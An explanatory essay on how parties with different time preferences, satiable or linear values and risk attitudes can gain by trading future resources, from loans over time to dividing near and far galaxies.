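# Gains from trade between value systems with different time horizons over future resources

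## How value systems can differ about the future, and why differences allow trade

Gains from trade are the benefits two parties get from an exchange that both prefer to no exchange. Economists mostly study these gains in markets, where people trade because their tastes or skills differ. People also differ about what would make the future good, and these differences make trade possible too. They may one day have to divide far more than any market has handled, including the energy of the Sun, other planets and perhaps other galaxies.

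Suppose two parties must divide future resources. The local party wants good lives for people on and near Earth this century. The universal party wants as much flourishing as possible, wherever and whenever it happens. If they split everything equally, the local party gets half of the remote galaxies, which it has little use for, and the universal party gets half of the land and sunlight near Earth, which it values no more than land and sunlight anywhere else. If the local party trades its share of the galaxies for a larger share of the nearby resources, both do better by their own standards, without having to settle their disagreement about the future first.

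Each party to a trade has a value system, a set of aims that ranks possible futures. A person, group, institution or AI system can have one. Parties can bargain themselves or have an agent, human or AI, do it for them. The person or group an agent acts for is called the principal. When a government negotiates a treaty, for example, its citizens are the principals.

Milder versions of the two parties' positions appear in ordinary policy. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) want the benefits of very advanced AI to meet two conditions: life from Earth should eventually reach its full potential, and progress should come soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of it. They add that the weight each condition deserves depends on an actor's values.

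### Discounting, and what it leaves out

Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a value system reduces the weight of later benefits. If the rate stays constant, a benefit some years away has this weight, compared with the same benefit today:

weight = e^(−rate × years)

where e is about 2.718. Take a patient party that discounts at 1% a year and an impatient one that discounts at 5%. For a benefit 100 years away, the patient party's weight is e^(−1), or about 0.37. The impatient party's is e^(−5), or about 0.007. One rate is five times the other, but the weights at 100 years differ by a factor of about 55, and the factor keeps growing with time. "Patient" is only a comparison, though. At 1,000 years even the 1% party gives a benefit less than a ten-thousandth of its present weight, whereas the universal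 party, with a rate of zero, still counts it in full.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very advanced AI might go, describes a choice that pulls such parties apart in its essay *No Easy Eutopia*. An option makes next year better by some amount. It also makes every year from a century and a half onwards worse by half that amount, for a million years. By the formula, the impatient party puts the losses at less than 1% of the gain and accepts. The patient party puts them at about eleven times the gain and refuses. For a party that does not discount, they come to nearly 500,000 times the gain. (Forethought's own illustration has a party discounting at 2% accept the option. That case is closer than the essay suggests: the losses come out about a quarter larger than the gain, and would have to start a decade or so later for the party to say yes.)

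Governments discount the future mostly for other reasons. Broome's *Discounting the Future* (1994) distinguishes discounting commodities, the things people buy and sell, from discounting well-being, and calls only the second "pure". One can consistently discount commodities without discounting well-being. The usual reason to do so is growing wealth. If people in 2100 are richer, an extra unit of consumption will do them less good than it would do someone today. In the Ramsey equation, which Penn State's *Discount Rate* explains, the discount rate for consumption is the pure rate of time preference plus the growth rate of consumption per person multiplied by a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If the pure rate is zero, growth is 2% a year and the multiplier is 1, a planner discounts consumption at 2% a year while counting everybody's well-being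 equally.

Risk can produce the same weights as pure time preference. Suppose a danger has about a 1% chance each year of wiping out some future benefit. The chance that the benefit survives a century is then about 0.37, so a party with no pure time preference gives it the same weight that the patient party gives to a safe benefit a century away. If the danger were removed, this party would stop discounting, but the patient party would still discount as before.

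The distinction matters for trade because growth and danger are facts about the world that apply to both parties alike. Parties who agreed on all such facts could still differ in their pure rates of time preference. The separation is not perfectly clean, since the multiplier in the Ramsey equation is partly a value judgement, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves also discusses pure time preference, the multiplier and uncertainty separately in her survey of the debate.

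People have long disagreed about whether anyone should have a positive pure rate. Frank Ramsey, after whom the equation is named, called the practice "ethically indefensible" but allowed for it in some of his models. Broome thinks most philosophers oppose it and more economists oppose it than approve, though he cites a sustained defence by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal. Parties can trade without settling this question as long as they differ, and informed people do differ, at least on the overall rate. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 experts on the rate that governments should use for long-term projects. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, but recommendations in the working-paper version ranged from 0 to 10%. These rates combine pure time preference with the other grounds for discounting, so their range overstates the difference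 in values that a trade could draw on.

A high discount rate can also be a reason to wait. Bostrom and colleagues point out that someone who heavily discounts the later years of a long life might prefer to delay superintelligent AI until they are close to death, because its arrival could bring a period of extra danger.

### How much is enough, and how much risk

Value systems also differ in how much they gain from additional resources. Satiable values need only a modest amount to be almost fully met. A group that wants one healthy Earth, for example, gains little from a second. On linear values, twice the resources are always twice as good. The standard example is somebody who wants as many happy lives as possible. Forethought puts the number of galaxies that humanity could ever affect at 20 billion, so on a linear view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth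 of what was possible. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses the term "easygoers" for people who would get nearly everything they want from that same society.

One person can hold both kinds of values. Somebody might want a comfortable life, which takes limited resources, and want to spend the rest on an aim that more resources would always advance. This person looks satiable while poor, but once rich bargains over each additional galaxy as a linear party would. A view can also place a ceiling on value without being satiable. If the ceiling applies to the goodness of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to bring the total noticeably closer to it, so Forethought treats such a view as linear in practice.

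The remaining difference is in attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral party is indifferent between 50 planets for certain and a coin toss for 100 planets or none, because the averages are equal. A risk-averse party prefers the certain 50 and would settle for fewer, sometimes far fewer. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a party with even odds of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1, an average of just over 5,000. If the party values every tenfold increase equally, it would accept as little as 100 units for certain instead of the gamble, because rising from 100 to 10,000 and falling from 100 to 1 are both hundredfold changes.

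The two kinds of difference are connected. A party that values each extra unit less than the last has a reason to avoid gambles, since the units it might win matter less to it than the ones it might lose. A party that values each extra unit more than the last can have a reason to gamble. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in reach gives this agent only a quarter of the value of the whole, so it would rather toss a coin for everything than split it evenly. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

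### From differences to gains

Suppose there are 100 units of resources near Earth and 100 far away. The local party values a near unit at 1 and a far unit at 0.1, while the universal party values every unit at 1. Without a deal, each party holds half of each resource.

| Outcome | Local party holds | Universal party holds | Value to local party | Value to universal party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 near, 50 far | 50 near, 50 far | 55 | 100 |
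| Swap: 50 far units for 20 near | 70 near | 30 near, 100 far | 70 | 130 |
| Local party takes everything | 100 near, 100 far | nothing | 110 | 0 |

The disagreement point is what each party gets without a deal, which here is 55 for the local party and 100 for the universal party. Both do better under the swap. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. The swap meets this test, but the equal split does not. The last row, in which the universal party has nothing, also meets it, because any change that helped the universal party would make the local party worse off. Pareto efficiency therefore rules out waste but not unfairness. Each party's values have their own scale, so the swap's payoffs of 130 for the universal party and 70 for the local party don't show that the universal party does better.

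The gains come from the parties' different exchange rates between near and far units. The local party would give up ten far units for one near unit, while the universal party would give up only one. Both are therefore better off if the local party gives the universal party the 50 far units in exchange for anything between 5 and 50 near units. If both parties valued near and far units in the same proportion, no swap of one for the other could help them both, however much they disagreed about what to do with the units afterwards.

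A disagreement point can also be a fight. Tomasik describes a race to control the first general AI between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if that means losing most wild habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that this deal is worth about 60 to each side, for certain. The numbers are invented, but both sides can gain from such a deal because each secures what matters most to it and concedes on what matters less.

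### Which differences would last

Both examples take today's disagreements and project them a long way forward. Would a far more advanced society still have reasons to trade? Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), think that it would, and list four differences between groups that could persist:

- They may value different kinds of resource. Some may want star systems with rocky planets to live on, and others may want to preserve the most beautiful parts of the cosmos.
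- They may value different locations. One group may care especially about our own solar system while another has no preference between it and a distant galaxy, which could let one group keep the Milky Way and another take the rest.
- They may have different rates of pure time preference. Some may want tradeable goods soon, for instance to benefit people now alive, and others may not mind when they get theirs.
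- They may have different attitudes to risk, where no technology can remove the risk. Even a very advanced society might be unable to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

Differing forecasts are missing from the list, although much of today's trading depends on them. For example, one investor sells a share expecting it to fall, and another buys it expecting it to rise. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligent advice would make such differences less common and so reduce trading, other things being equal. This seems right for forecasts, since better evidence should bring the two investors closer to agreement. But evidence about a distant galaxy gives nobody a reason to start caring about it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect long reflection to drive many people's values further apart, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different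 directions get further apart the longer they walk.

People can have reason to trade risk even when they agree about the odds. In an example from Forethought, a farmer sells a harvest in advance at a fixed price to a speculator, and the two may share exactly the same forecast. The farmer needs a minimum price, while the speculator accepts the risk of a bad year in return for a higher average profit.

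The case for trade is weakest between views that are both linear and free of discounting, where Moorhouse and MacAskill think mutual gains are especially unlikely. Each party wants every galaxy, at every date, for its own favourite use, so the two have the same exchange rates and nothing to swap. Similar values can make trade harder. Two believers who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Both parties can still gain if one use of resources serves both views, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that it is more promising for everyone to contribute to something they all value. It acknowledges that other forms of moral trade, in which each side accepts an exchange because its own moral view judges the result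 better, work less well among linear parties.

How much this matters depends on how common such values become. They are unusual now. Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons to expect more of them. Reflection with the help of superintelligent AI may lead people to adopt them, and great wealth may satisfy people's satiable wants and leave only the linear ones. If so, the best time to bargain may be fairly early. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly have in mind bargaining before anyone has settled much of space, when the parties would be exchanging options and claims on resources nobody had yet reached.

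Anyone asked to accept a claim on an unreached galaxy would want to know exactly what the parties can trade across time, distance and risk. They would also want to know how to divide the gains, since any transfer of 5 to 50 near units in return would leave both sides better off. One answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains, but it depends on what happens if they walk away. They would also ask whether the deal is right if it binds people who had no part in making it, and whether it will hold once the impatient side has had its share and the patient side is still waiting.

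## Trade across time: the impatient party first, the patient party later

Suppose the patient party, which discounts at 1% a year, and the impatient party, which discounts at 5%, jointly own a solar plant that will produce the same amount of energy every year, forever. They can't store the energy, so they have to divide each year's output that year. Each party's value is linear in the energy it receives. Both would do better if the impatient party took all the output for a long initial period and the patient party took all of it afterward than if they split the output equally every year.

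It helps to measure each party's payoff as a fraction of what the whole stream would be worth to it. Having all the energy forever then counts as 1 for each party, and an equal split counts as 0.50. (A party with a discount rate of zero has no such scale, because an endless stream would be infinitely valuable to it.) If the impatient party takes everything for the first T years and the patient party takes everything afterwards, the payoffs are:

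impatient party: 1 − e^(−0.05 × T)

patient party: e^(−0.01 × T)

With a handover after 30 years, the impatient party gets about 0.78 and the patient party about 0.74. Both numbers are well above a half because the first 30 years hold 78% of the stream's value for the impatient party but only 26% for the patient one.

| Handover after | Impatient party | Patient party |
|---|---|---|
| No handover, equal split every year | 0.50 | 0.50 |
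| 14 years | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 20 years | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 30 years | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 40 years | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 69 years | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Any date between about 14 and 69 years leaves both parties better off than the equal split. How they might settle on one is a question for bargaining theory.

### Why the efficient deals have a single handover

Both parties can gain by swapping under any deal that gives the patient party some of the energy in year 10 and the impatient party some in year 60. The impatient party weights year 10 about 12 times as heavily as year 60, so it would give up as many as 12 units in year 60 for one more in year 10. The patient party weights year 10 only about 1.65 times as heavily, so it would trade that unit for anything above 1.65 units in year 60. A swap of four year-60 units for one year-10 unit, for example, would benefit both.

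The same goes for any two years in which the patient party holds some of the earlier output and the impatient party some of the later. A deal is Pareto-efficient only when no such pair of years remains, so the impatient party has everything up to some date and the patient party everything after it. The gains are largest when the two years are far apart. For consecutive years, the impatient party's exchange rate is about 1.05 and the patient party's about 1.01, so there is little to gain from trading, but for years a century apart the rates are about 148 and 2.7.

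If both parties discounted at the same rate, their exchange rates between any two years would match, and they would have nothing to swap. Kochov and Song (2023), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, note that, more generally, when players with standard preferences share one discount rate, trading over time gives them nothing they could not get within a single round.

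The argument also depends on the parties being free to swap several late units for one early unit. *Who Cares More?* (2021) examines a problem where they can't, in which many agents wait for deliveries of the same good and a planner chooses the order. Serving the impatient agents first is best when the other agents are very patient. Otherwise it can be better to serve some impatient agents, then the patient ones, then the remaining impatient ones. An impatient agent who has missed the early slots has already lost most of the delivery's value to it, so further delay makes little difference, while a patient agent still has a lot to lose from a very long wait.

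### When each extra unit is worth less than the last

A sudden handover suits parties with linear values, but few people would accept having nothing after year 30. Suppose instead that the parties have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of a party's energy in a given year is equally valuable to it, and having nothing is intolerable.

Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, work out how a group should share a flow of goods when its members discount at different rates. Each efficient deal corresponds to a set of weights, one per party, which represent how strongly the deal favours each. In every year, an extra unit must add the same amount to the weighted total whichever party receives it, since otherwise moving a little from one party to the other would raise that total. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit is worth 1 divided by what the party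 already has, so the condition becomes:

share of party i at time t is proportional to w_i × e^(−rate_i × t)

where w_i is party i's weight. If the two weights are equal, the patient party's share is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.04 × t)). It starts at half, reaches about 88% after 50 years and about 98% after 100.

This deal is efficient, but the impatient party would not accept it in place of an equal split, because its share starts at half and only falls. To compensate it for what it gives up later, the deal has to give it a larger weight, so that it starts with more than half. If each party's weight equals its discount rate, the impatient party's weight is five times the other's. The impatient party then starts with 83% of the energy, and the patient party overtakes it after about 40 years.

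The change is more sudden when extra resources lose their value more slowly. In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, two parties discount at 20% and 5% and have nearly linear values. The group behaves almost exactly like the impatient party for about nine years and almost exactly like the patient one after that. Gollier and Zeckhauser also consider parties who each need a minimum to live on and have linear values above it. The surplus then passes from one party to the other at a single date, but neither falls below the minimum. Guaranteeing each party a minimum in this way would make a sudden handover much easier to accept.

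### The market version: the patient lend to the impatient

The 30-year deal is a loan, so the parties do not need to negotiate a handover date if they can trade in a market. The patient party lends its half of the energy to the impatient party for 30 years, and the impatient party then repays with its own half forever. The loan earns about 2.3% a year, which is more than the 1% the patient party requires for waiting and less than the 5% the impatient party would accept. A handover after 69 years would lower the rate to about 1%, leaving the patient party no gain from lending, while a handover after 14 years would raise it to about 5%, leaving the impatient party no gain from borrowing.

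Suppose instead that the parties have logarithmic utility and each starts with half of every year's energy. If they can trade claims on any future year's energy, they reach the deal in which each party's weight equals its discount rate. This deal is as good for the impatient party as receiving 65% of the energy every year, and as good for the patient party as receiving 60%. Both do better than with their original half, but not as well as the parties with linear values, for whom the 30-year handover was worth 78% and 74%. The gains are smaller because a party that suffers badly in lean years cannot concentrate its consumption as heavily in the years it prefers.

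The interest rate in this market changes over time. Gollier and Zeckhauser show that the discount rate of a group that shares efficiently is a weighted average of its members' rates. Members who better tolerate swings in their consumption get more weight, because they do the waiting when the group postpones consumption. With logarithmic utility, a member's tolerance is proportional to its consumption, so each party's rate is weighted by its share of consumption at the time.

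| Year | Patient party's share, equal weights | Patient party's share, market starting from an equal split | Interest rate in that market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% | 4.3% |
| 25 | 73% | 35% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 88% | 60% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 98% | 92% | 1.3% |

The group's discount rate falls over time towards the lowest rate among its members. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that it declines whenever members have constant but different rates and, as economists usually assume, tolerate swings in consumption better the more they consume. A group should therefore discount short projects at close to its impatient members' rate and very long ones at close to its most patient members' rate, because those are the members whose consumption each project would mostly affect. The result assumes that the group can keep moving consumption between members and that they can commit to the whole plan at the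 start.

With more than two parties, the same party can lend in one period and borrow in another. In another of the paper's examples, the group contains people with every possible discount rate, averaging 5%. The group's rate starts at 7.5% and falls to 5% after 20 years. People who discount at more than 7.5% consume less each year from the start. Those who are more patient consume more each year at first, then less. By the paper's formula, consumption peaks after 20 years for someone who discounts at 5%, and after 260 years for someone who discounts at 1%. So the patient party in the solar example would lend for a long time, but would eventually consume less and leave more for anyone even more patient.

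Gollier and Zeckhauser find that a richer group discounts less at every horizon if its more patient members are also those whose tolerance rises faster with consumption. This could be important when future resources are very large, but patience and tolerance might not be linked in this way.

### Who ends up owning everything

In the solar example the total never changes, but in a real economy people can increase it by saving. Frank Ramsey ended his 1928 paper on saving by guessing that this would lead society to divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

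*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) confirmed a version of the guess. The households in its model earn wages, may own capital and cannot borrow. In the economy's only steady state, where nothing changes any more, the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household lives on its wages. To see why, suppose there are two households, which discount at 1% and 5%. The patient one keeps saving as long as capital returns more than 1%, and its saving pushes the return down. Once the return is below 5%, the impatient household would rather spend its capital than keep it. The economy settles only when the return has fallen to 1% and the impatient household has only its wages left to spend.

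An economy might never reach its steady state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, report that later researchers modeled Becker's economy in separate periods and found that ownership and output could cycle or behave chaotically. In one example, even the most patient household kept running out of capital. Mitra and Sorger then treated time as continuous, as Ramsey had, and found that on every possible path the most patient household owns everything from some date onward, and that all the paths are efficient. Because the result depends on how time is modeled, it is better evidence that ownership tends strongly toward the most patient household than that it always ends up there.

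How little the impatient end up with depends on how much of their future resources they can pledge. Becker's households always keep their wages because they cannot borrow against them. Truman Bewley had studied an economy without that limit, in which everyone except the most patient consumes nothing after some finite time. The impatient party is also left with nothing in the solar example with linear values, because it trades away all of its later energy.

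All of these models treat patience as fixed. Kochov and Song let it vary with how well a party is doing, so even two identical parties can come to discount the future differently and have something to trade. If doing badly makes people less patient, small differences grow, because the party that gives up future resources becomes increasingly willing to give up the rest. If doing badly makes people more patient, the parties keep switching roles, and the efficient arrangement is to take turns repeatedly. Economists have defended both assumptions. Irving Fisher, for instance, supported the first by arguing that present needs are more pressing for the poor. A single handover therefore depends on discount rates staying fixed, which may be more plausible for an institution with a written mandate than for a person.

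### When both parties fund the same thing

So far, energy that one party used was lost to the other. But when two donors both want to fund malaria prevention, each benefits from what the other spends. They can still disagree about when to spend.

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who share a cause but differ in patience. Each has a fixed budget to spend now or invest for later, and extra spending at any one time does less and less good. In the simplest versions, the patient funder spends nothing early on because it considers the early years already overfunded. The impatient funder spends its whole budget in those years because it expects someone else to fund the later ones.

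This resembles the efficient deal in the solar example, but the outcome can be inefficient. While the impatient funder is paying for everything, it chooses the rate of spending that is best for itself. Spending slightly more slowly would make almost no difference to it but would clearly benefit the patient funder. The patient funder could therefore pay the impatient one to slow down, at a price that would leave both better off, but this trade doesn't happen without an agreement.

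Trammell compares three versions of the game, looking in each for an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither funder would want to change on its own:

- Both funders commit to a spending schedule at the same moment. There is one equilibrium and it is inefficient.
- The impatient funder commits first and the patient funder responds. Again there is one equilibrium and it is inefficient.
- Neither commits, and each can keep adjusting its spending in response to what both have done so far. There are many equilibria, some efficient and some not.

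The ability to respond makes cooperation possible, though not certain, because a funder can reward or punish what the other has done. It also tends to favour the impatient funder, which can spend its budget early and leave the patient one to pay for everything afterwards, much as if it had committed first.

Waiting can be extremely valuable to a small patient funder. A funder with 1% of the money for a cause adds only 1% to already well-funded years if it spends at the same pace as everybody else, but if it invests until the others have run out, it can fund years that would otherwise get nothing. Trammell finds that as the patient funder's share of the initial budget shrinks towards zero, its payoff from acting patiently typically grows without limit relative to its payoff from acting on a higher discount rate. Laws that force charitable funds to pay out a minimum amount each year could therefore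 prevent such a funder from achieving most of what it hoped to.

Donors could also make the trade explicitly. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* sketches a contract between a donor who wants to save and one who wants to spend. For an agreed number of years, the saver gives a fixed sum each year to whatever the spender chooses. After that, the spender gives a fixed sum each year to whatever the saver chooses, including further saving. As in the solar example, the impatient party benefits first. The contract resembles a bet, and the donors may differ in their forecasts as well as their values.

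### An experiment with patient and impatient players

People may not find such a trade on their own. They would have to notice that they value time differently, and the patient side would have to give something up first. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) tested whether people find such trades, using 204 participants in a laboratory at Princeton.

Participants played a game in pairs over many rounds. In each round, both players chose one of two actions. If their choices matched in one way, the first player earned 6 points and the second earned 1. If they matched in the other way, the payoffs were reversed. If they didn't match, both earned nothing.

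The researchers could not control how patient their participants naturally were, so they used random stopping points to create patience. After each round, each player had a fixed chance of continuing, and only the rounds up to the stopping point counted towards that player's pay. A player with a 30% chance of continuing had only a 9% chance of being paid for round 3, so they had good reason to care mostly about round 1. The computer drew the two players' stopping points separately. Both kept playing in blocks of 12 rounds and learned only at the end of a block whether they had reached their stopping points.

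There were four treatments, and each participant took part in only one:

- Equal Low (42 people): both players had a 30% chance of continuing.
- Equal High (46 people): both had a 90% chance.
- Unequal Low (56 people): one had a 40% chance and the other 30%.
- Unequal Mixed (60 people): one had a 90% chance and the other 30%.

Everybody played ten games, each with a newly drawn partner. Partners could chat freely before each game but not during it. The main results come from the first 12 rounds of each of the last five games, by which time people had some practice.

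The prediction comes from the same reasoning as in the solar example. Each player's payoffs are scaled so that the whole stream of rounds is worth 1. In Unequal Mixed, round 2 makes up 21% of the total for the impatient player and 9% for the patient one, while round 3 makes up 6.3% and 8.1%. The sum of the scaled payoffs is therefore highest if the impatient player gets the 6 points in rounds 1 and 2 and the patient player gets them from round 3 onwards. In Unequal Low, the handover should come after round 1.

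| Treatment | Took turns throughout | Traded across time | Did something else | Of those, failed to match in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Low (30%, 30%) | 53% | 19% | 28% | 52% |
| Equal High (90%, 90%) | 91% | 0% | 9% | 20% |
| Unequal Low (40%, 30%) | 39% | 22% | 39% | 18% |
| Unequal Mixed (90%, 30%) | 1% | 93% | 6% | 33% |

When one player was much more patient than the other, nearly all pairs traded. Of the pairs that traded, 70% handed over after three rounds, one round later than predicted, and 29% after two. The extra round gives more of the gains to the impatient player, and the trade is still Pareto efficient, as is any trade with only one handover. With a handover after three rounds, the impatient player could expect about 8.4 points and the patient player about 46. If they had taken turns throughout, starting with the impatient player, they could have expected about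 6.9 and 34.

Trading was hardly more common in Unequal Low than in Equal Low, but the small difference in patience improved coordination. Two equally impatient players both badly want the first round, and 10% of chats in Equal Low ended without an agreement, compared with under 1% in Unequal Low. Agranov and colleagues think the difference in patience gave the players an obvious way to decide who should go first. Of the pairs in Unequal Low that agreed to take turns, 85% let the more impatient player begin, even though that player's chance of continuing was only ten percentage points lower.

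Players mostly kept their agreements. In Equal High and Unequal Mixed, nobody who had agreed to take turns or trade broke the agreement. In each of the other two treatments, seven pairs that had agreed to take turns had a player who broke the agreement within the first two rounds, and in 11 of those 14 pairs the partner retaliated in the next round. Concern for fairness seems to have played little part in the trading, since fewer than 5% of participants in Unequal Mixed mentioned it when they described what had guided them.

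### From twelve rounds to several centuries

The experiment is good evidence that people can see the gains from trading across time and agree on a sensible deal within minutes, but the conditions were very favourable. Both players knew each other's chances of continuing, whereas a real party would have to guess how patient the other was and might be misled. The two people who made an agreement also carried it out, so no successor had to keep their promises. Participants earned about $24 on average for the tasks. Agranov and colleagues suggest testing other games, a wider range of discount rates, and play with more communication or none.

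The handover was also much easier than it would be in the solar example. If the players' choices failed to match, both got nothing, so an impatient player who refused to give way could not keep the 6 points, whereas the impatient party at the solar plant could keep all of the energy.

By the start of round 4, there was a 97% chance that the impatient player's rounds had already stopped counting, so it also had very little to lose by letting the other player have the 6 points from then on. By contrast, a party that discounts at 5% a year cares as much about the year ahead when year 30 arrives as it did at the beginning. It must then permanently give up a stream worth as much to it as the whole stream was on the day it signed. Whether it would do so depends on what holds it to the deal.

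## Trade across distance and scale: nearby resources for distant ones

Under the solar plant deal, the impatient party must hand everything over on a fixed date. If parties also want resources in different places, as the local and universal parties do, they can avoid the handover by dividing the universe into regions that each keeps permanently.

In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people hold common-sense ethical views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the minority settles every other galaxy within reach. If the majority's values are satiable, it loses almost nothing by giving up the other galaxies. The minority gives up one galaxy in about 20 billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill think some kind of trade could lead to this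 division even if the utilitarians were a very small minority.

Physics limits how much there is to divide. Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* that, because the expansion of space is speeding up, a signal sent from Earth today could only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That is less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe, and the proportion is shrinking. Gravity binds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies into the Local Group. In about 150 billion years, expansion will have carried every other group out of reach. The Local Group would make a natural near region, since eventually neither side could cross its border. All this assumes that the standard model of cosmology is right about the expansion.

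Distance also means delay, because nobody can reach a galaxy a million light years away in less than a million years. To a party that discounts at 1% a year, a benefit that far off is worth less than 10^-4,000 of the same benefit today. The patient party from the solar plant would therefore sell its claim on such a galaxy for almost nothing, just as the impatient one would, unless it expected to resell the claim sooner. The natural buyers are parties that do not discount at all.

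### Stratified utopia

*Stratified Utopia* (Nardo 2025) develops the proposal in more detail. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, need only resources on a human scale and give more weight to the near future. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are better satisfied the more resources they get, and weight all times equally. Most people hold some of both. Nardo imagines shells around Earth that serve more exotic values the further out they are. The innermost is today's world without extreme poverty or factory farming. In successive shells beyond it, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies, and live in simulations. The outermost shells hold minds built for maximum wellbeing, or matter arranged for purposes that nobody alive today would understand.

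A small example in the essay shows what the two sides gain. Let x be the exotic party's share of the near resources and y its share of the far ones. The values are:

mundane party: 100 × (1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic party: x + 100 × y

| Division | x | y | Value to mundane party | Value to exotic party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of both resources | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane party takes near, exotic party takes far | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
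| Mundane party takes far, exotic party takes near | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mundane party takes everything | 0 | 0 | 101 | 0 |

With full specialisation, each party gets 100 out of a possible 101. This division is the Nash bargaining solution if the equal split is the disagreement point.

The same formulas show that even a small minority could offer a worthwhile trade. Suppose the exotic party starts with only 1% of each resource, so its holdings are worth 1.01 to it, while the mundane party's holdings are worth 99.99 to their owner. The exotic party's near resources are worth 1 to the mundane party, which values its own far resources at only 0.99. If they swap these resources, each party ends up with holdings it values at 100, and the exotic party has multiplied its value about 99 times by giving up a small claim near Earth. With a starting share much below 1%, the exotic party couldn't buy all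 the far resources, but it could still multiply its value up to a hundredfold. A mundane majority that bargained harder could keep more of the gain.

Although the example is about satiable values, neither formula has a ceiling. The gains come entirely from the parties caring about different places. A party that wanted one galaxy, and did not mind which, would have little to gain from a swap if it already owned half the universe, though it might trade away its spare galaxies for very little. Satiable parties have a strong reason to bargain when someone else has a claim on the particular thing they want, such as half of the Earth.

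Nardo feels uneasy about one side getting nearly all the stars but thinks the division reasonable, because each side gives up only about 1% of what it could have had. On this view, the number of stars each side gets is a poor measure of fairness, much as gold or hours of labour are poor measures of what goods are worth. Nardo also proposes that in the best future, nobody should mourn the loss of something. Turning Earth over to exotic values would fail this test.

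### How likely such a division is

Nardo thinks four things would have to go right:

| Premise | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Value composition | Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place | 50% |
| Resource compatibility | They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
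| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% |

The probabilities multiply to about 5%. Nardo calls this multiplication naive, and later gives a range of 5 to 10% in reply to a commenter. If each premise's probability was estimated separately, 5% is probably too low, because some conditions would make several premises more likely. For instance, an early division would leave less time for either side's influence or wants to change.

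The case for efficient allocation is that very different processes could lead to it. In a market or a negotiation, each side would give up what it values less. A single ruler with both kinds of values, or an AI system acting on what humanity would want after much more thought, would put each resource to the use that served those values best. Nardo expects war to have this effect too, since each side would fight hardest for the region it cared about most. A commenter on the essay expects the winner of a real war to keep everything, which seems more likely, because an army that had just won the Earth would have little reason to leave the galaxies to the side it defeated.

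Trade doesn't seem to require comparable influence, since a party with 1% of each resource could buy all the distant ones in the example. But that party would need to be the only serious buyer. An AI system that wanted to turn every galaxy into paperclips would bid against it and raise the price. Aliens could also reduce the supply. Nardo cites a model by Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity meets expanding alien civilisations after 200 million to 2 billion years, when humanity controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Nardo worries that this might leave too little even for mundane values. It would hurt the exotic side, but 100,000 galaxies should be plenty for people who would be happy with one.

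Persistence has the lowest probability of the four. If the division were certain to last, the product would rise to about 17%. Nardo worries that a party whose values changed might try to seize what it had sold, which would be tempting if attacking a region were easier than defending it.

### When one side's existence ruins the other's ideal

The discussion so far assumes that each party cares only about its own holdings. The same commenter objected that some ideals are incompatible. One person may think the natural world is full of horrific suffering, while another thinks life in an environment run entirely by AI would be a kind of torture. The commenter thinks these two people cannot compromise.

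Nardo replied that the proposal depends on the values people actually have. People who object to suffering in nature usually care about total suffering across all time, so they should care far more about the distant galaxies than about one planet. Nardo had no good answer for someone whose only aim was to end all suffering on Earth, but thought such people rare. Contested holy places seemed to Nardo a more common problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if somebody destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. The commenter was not persuaded that the conflict over nature is rare, because some people want to preserve nature for its own sake and others want to end the suffering in it, so one group would lose out in any future.

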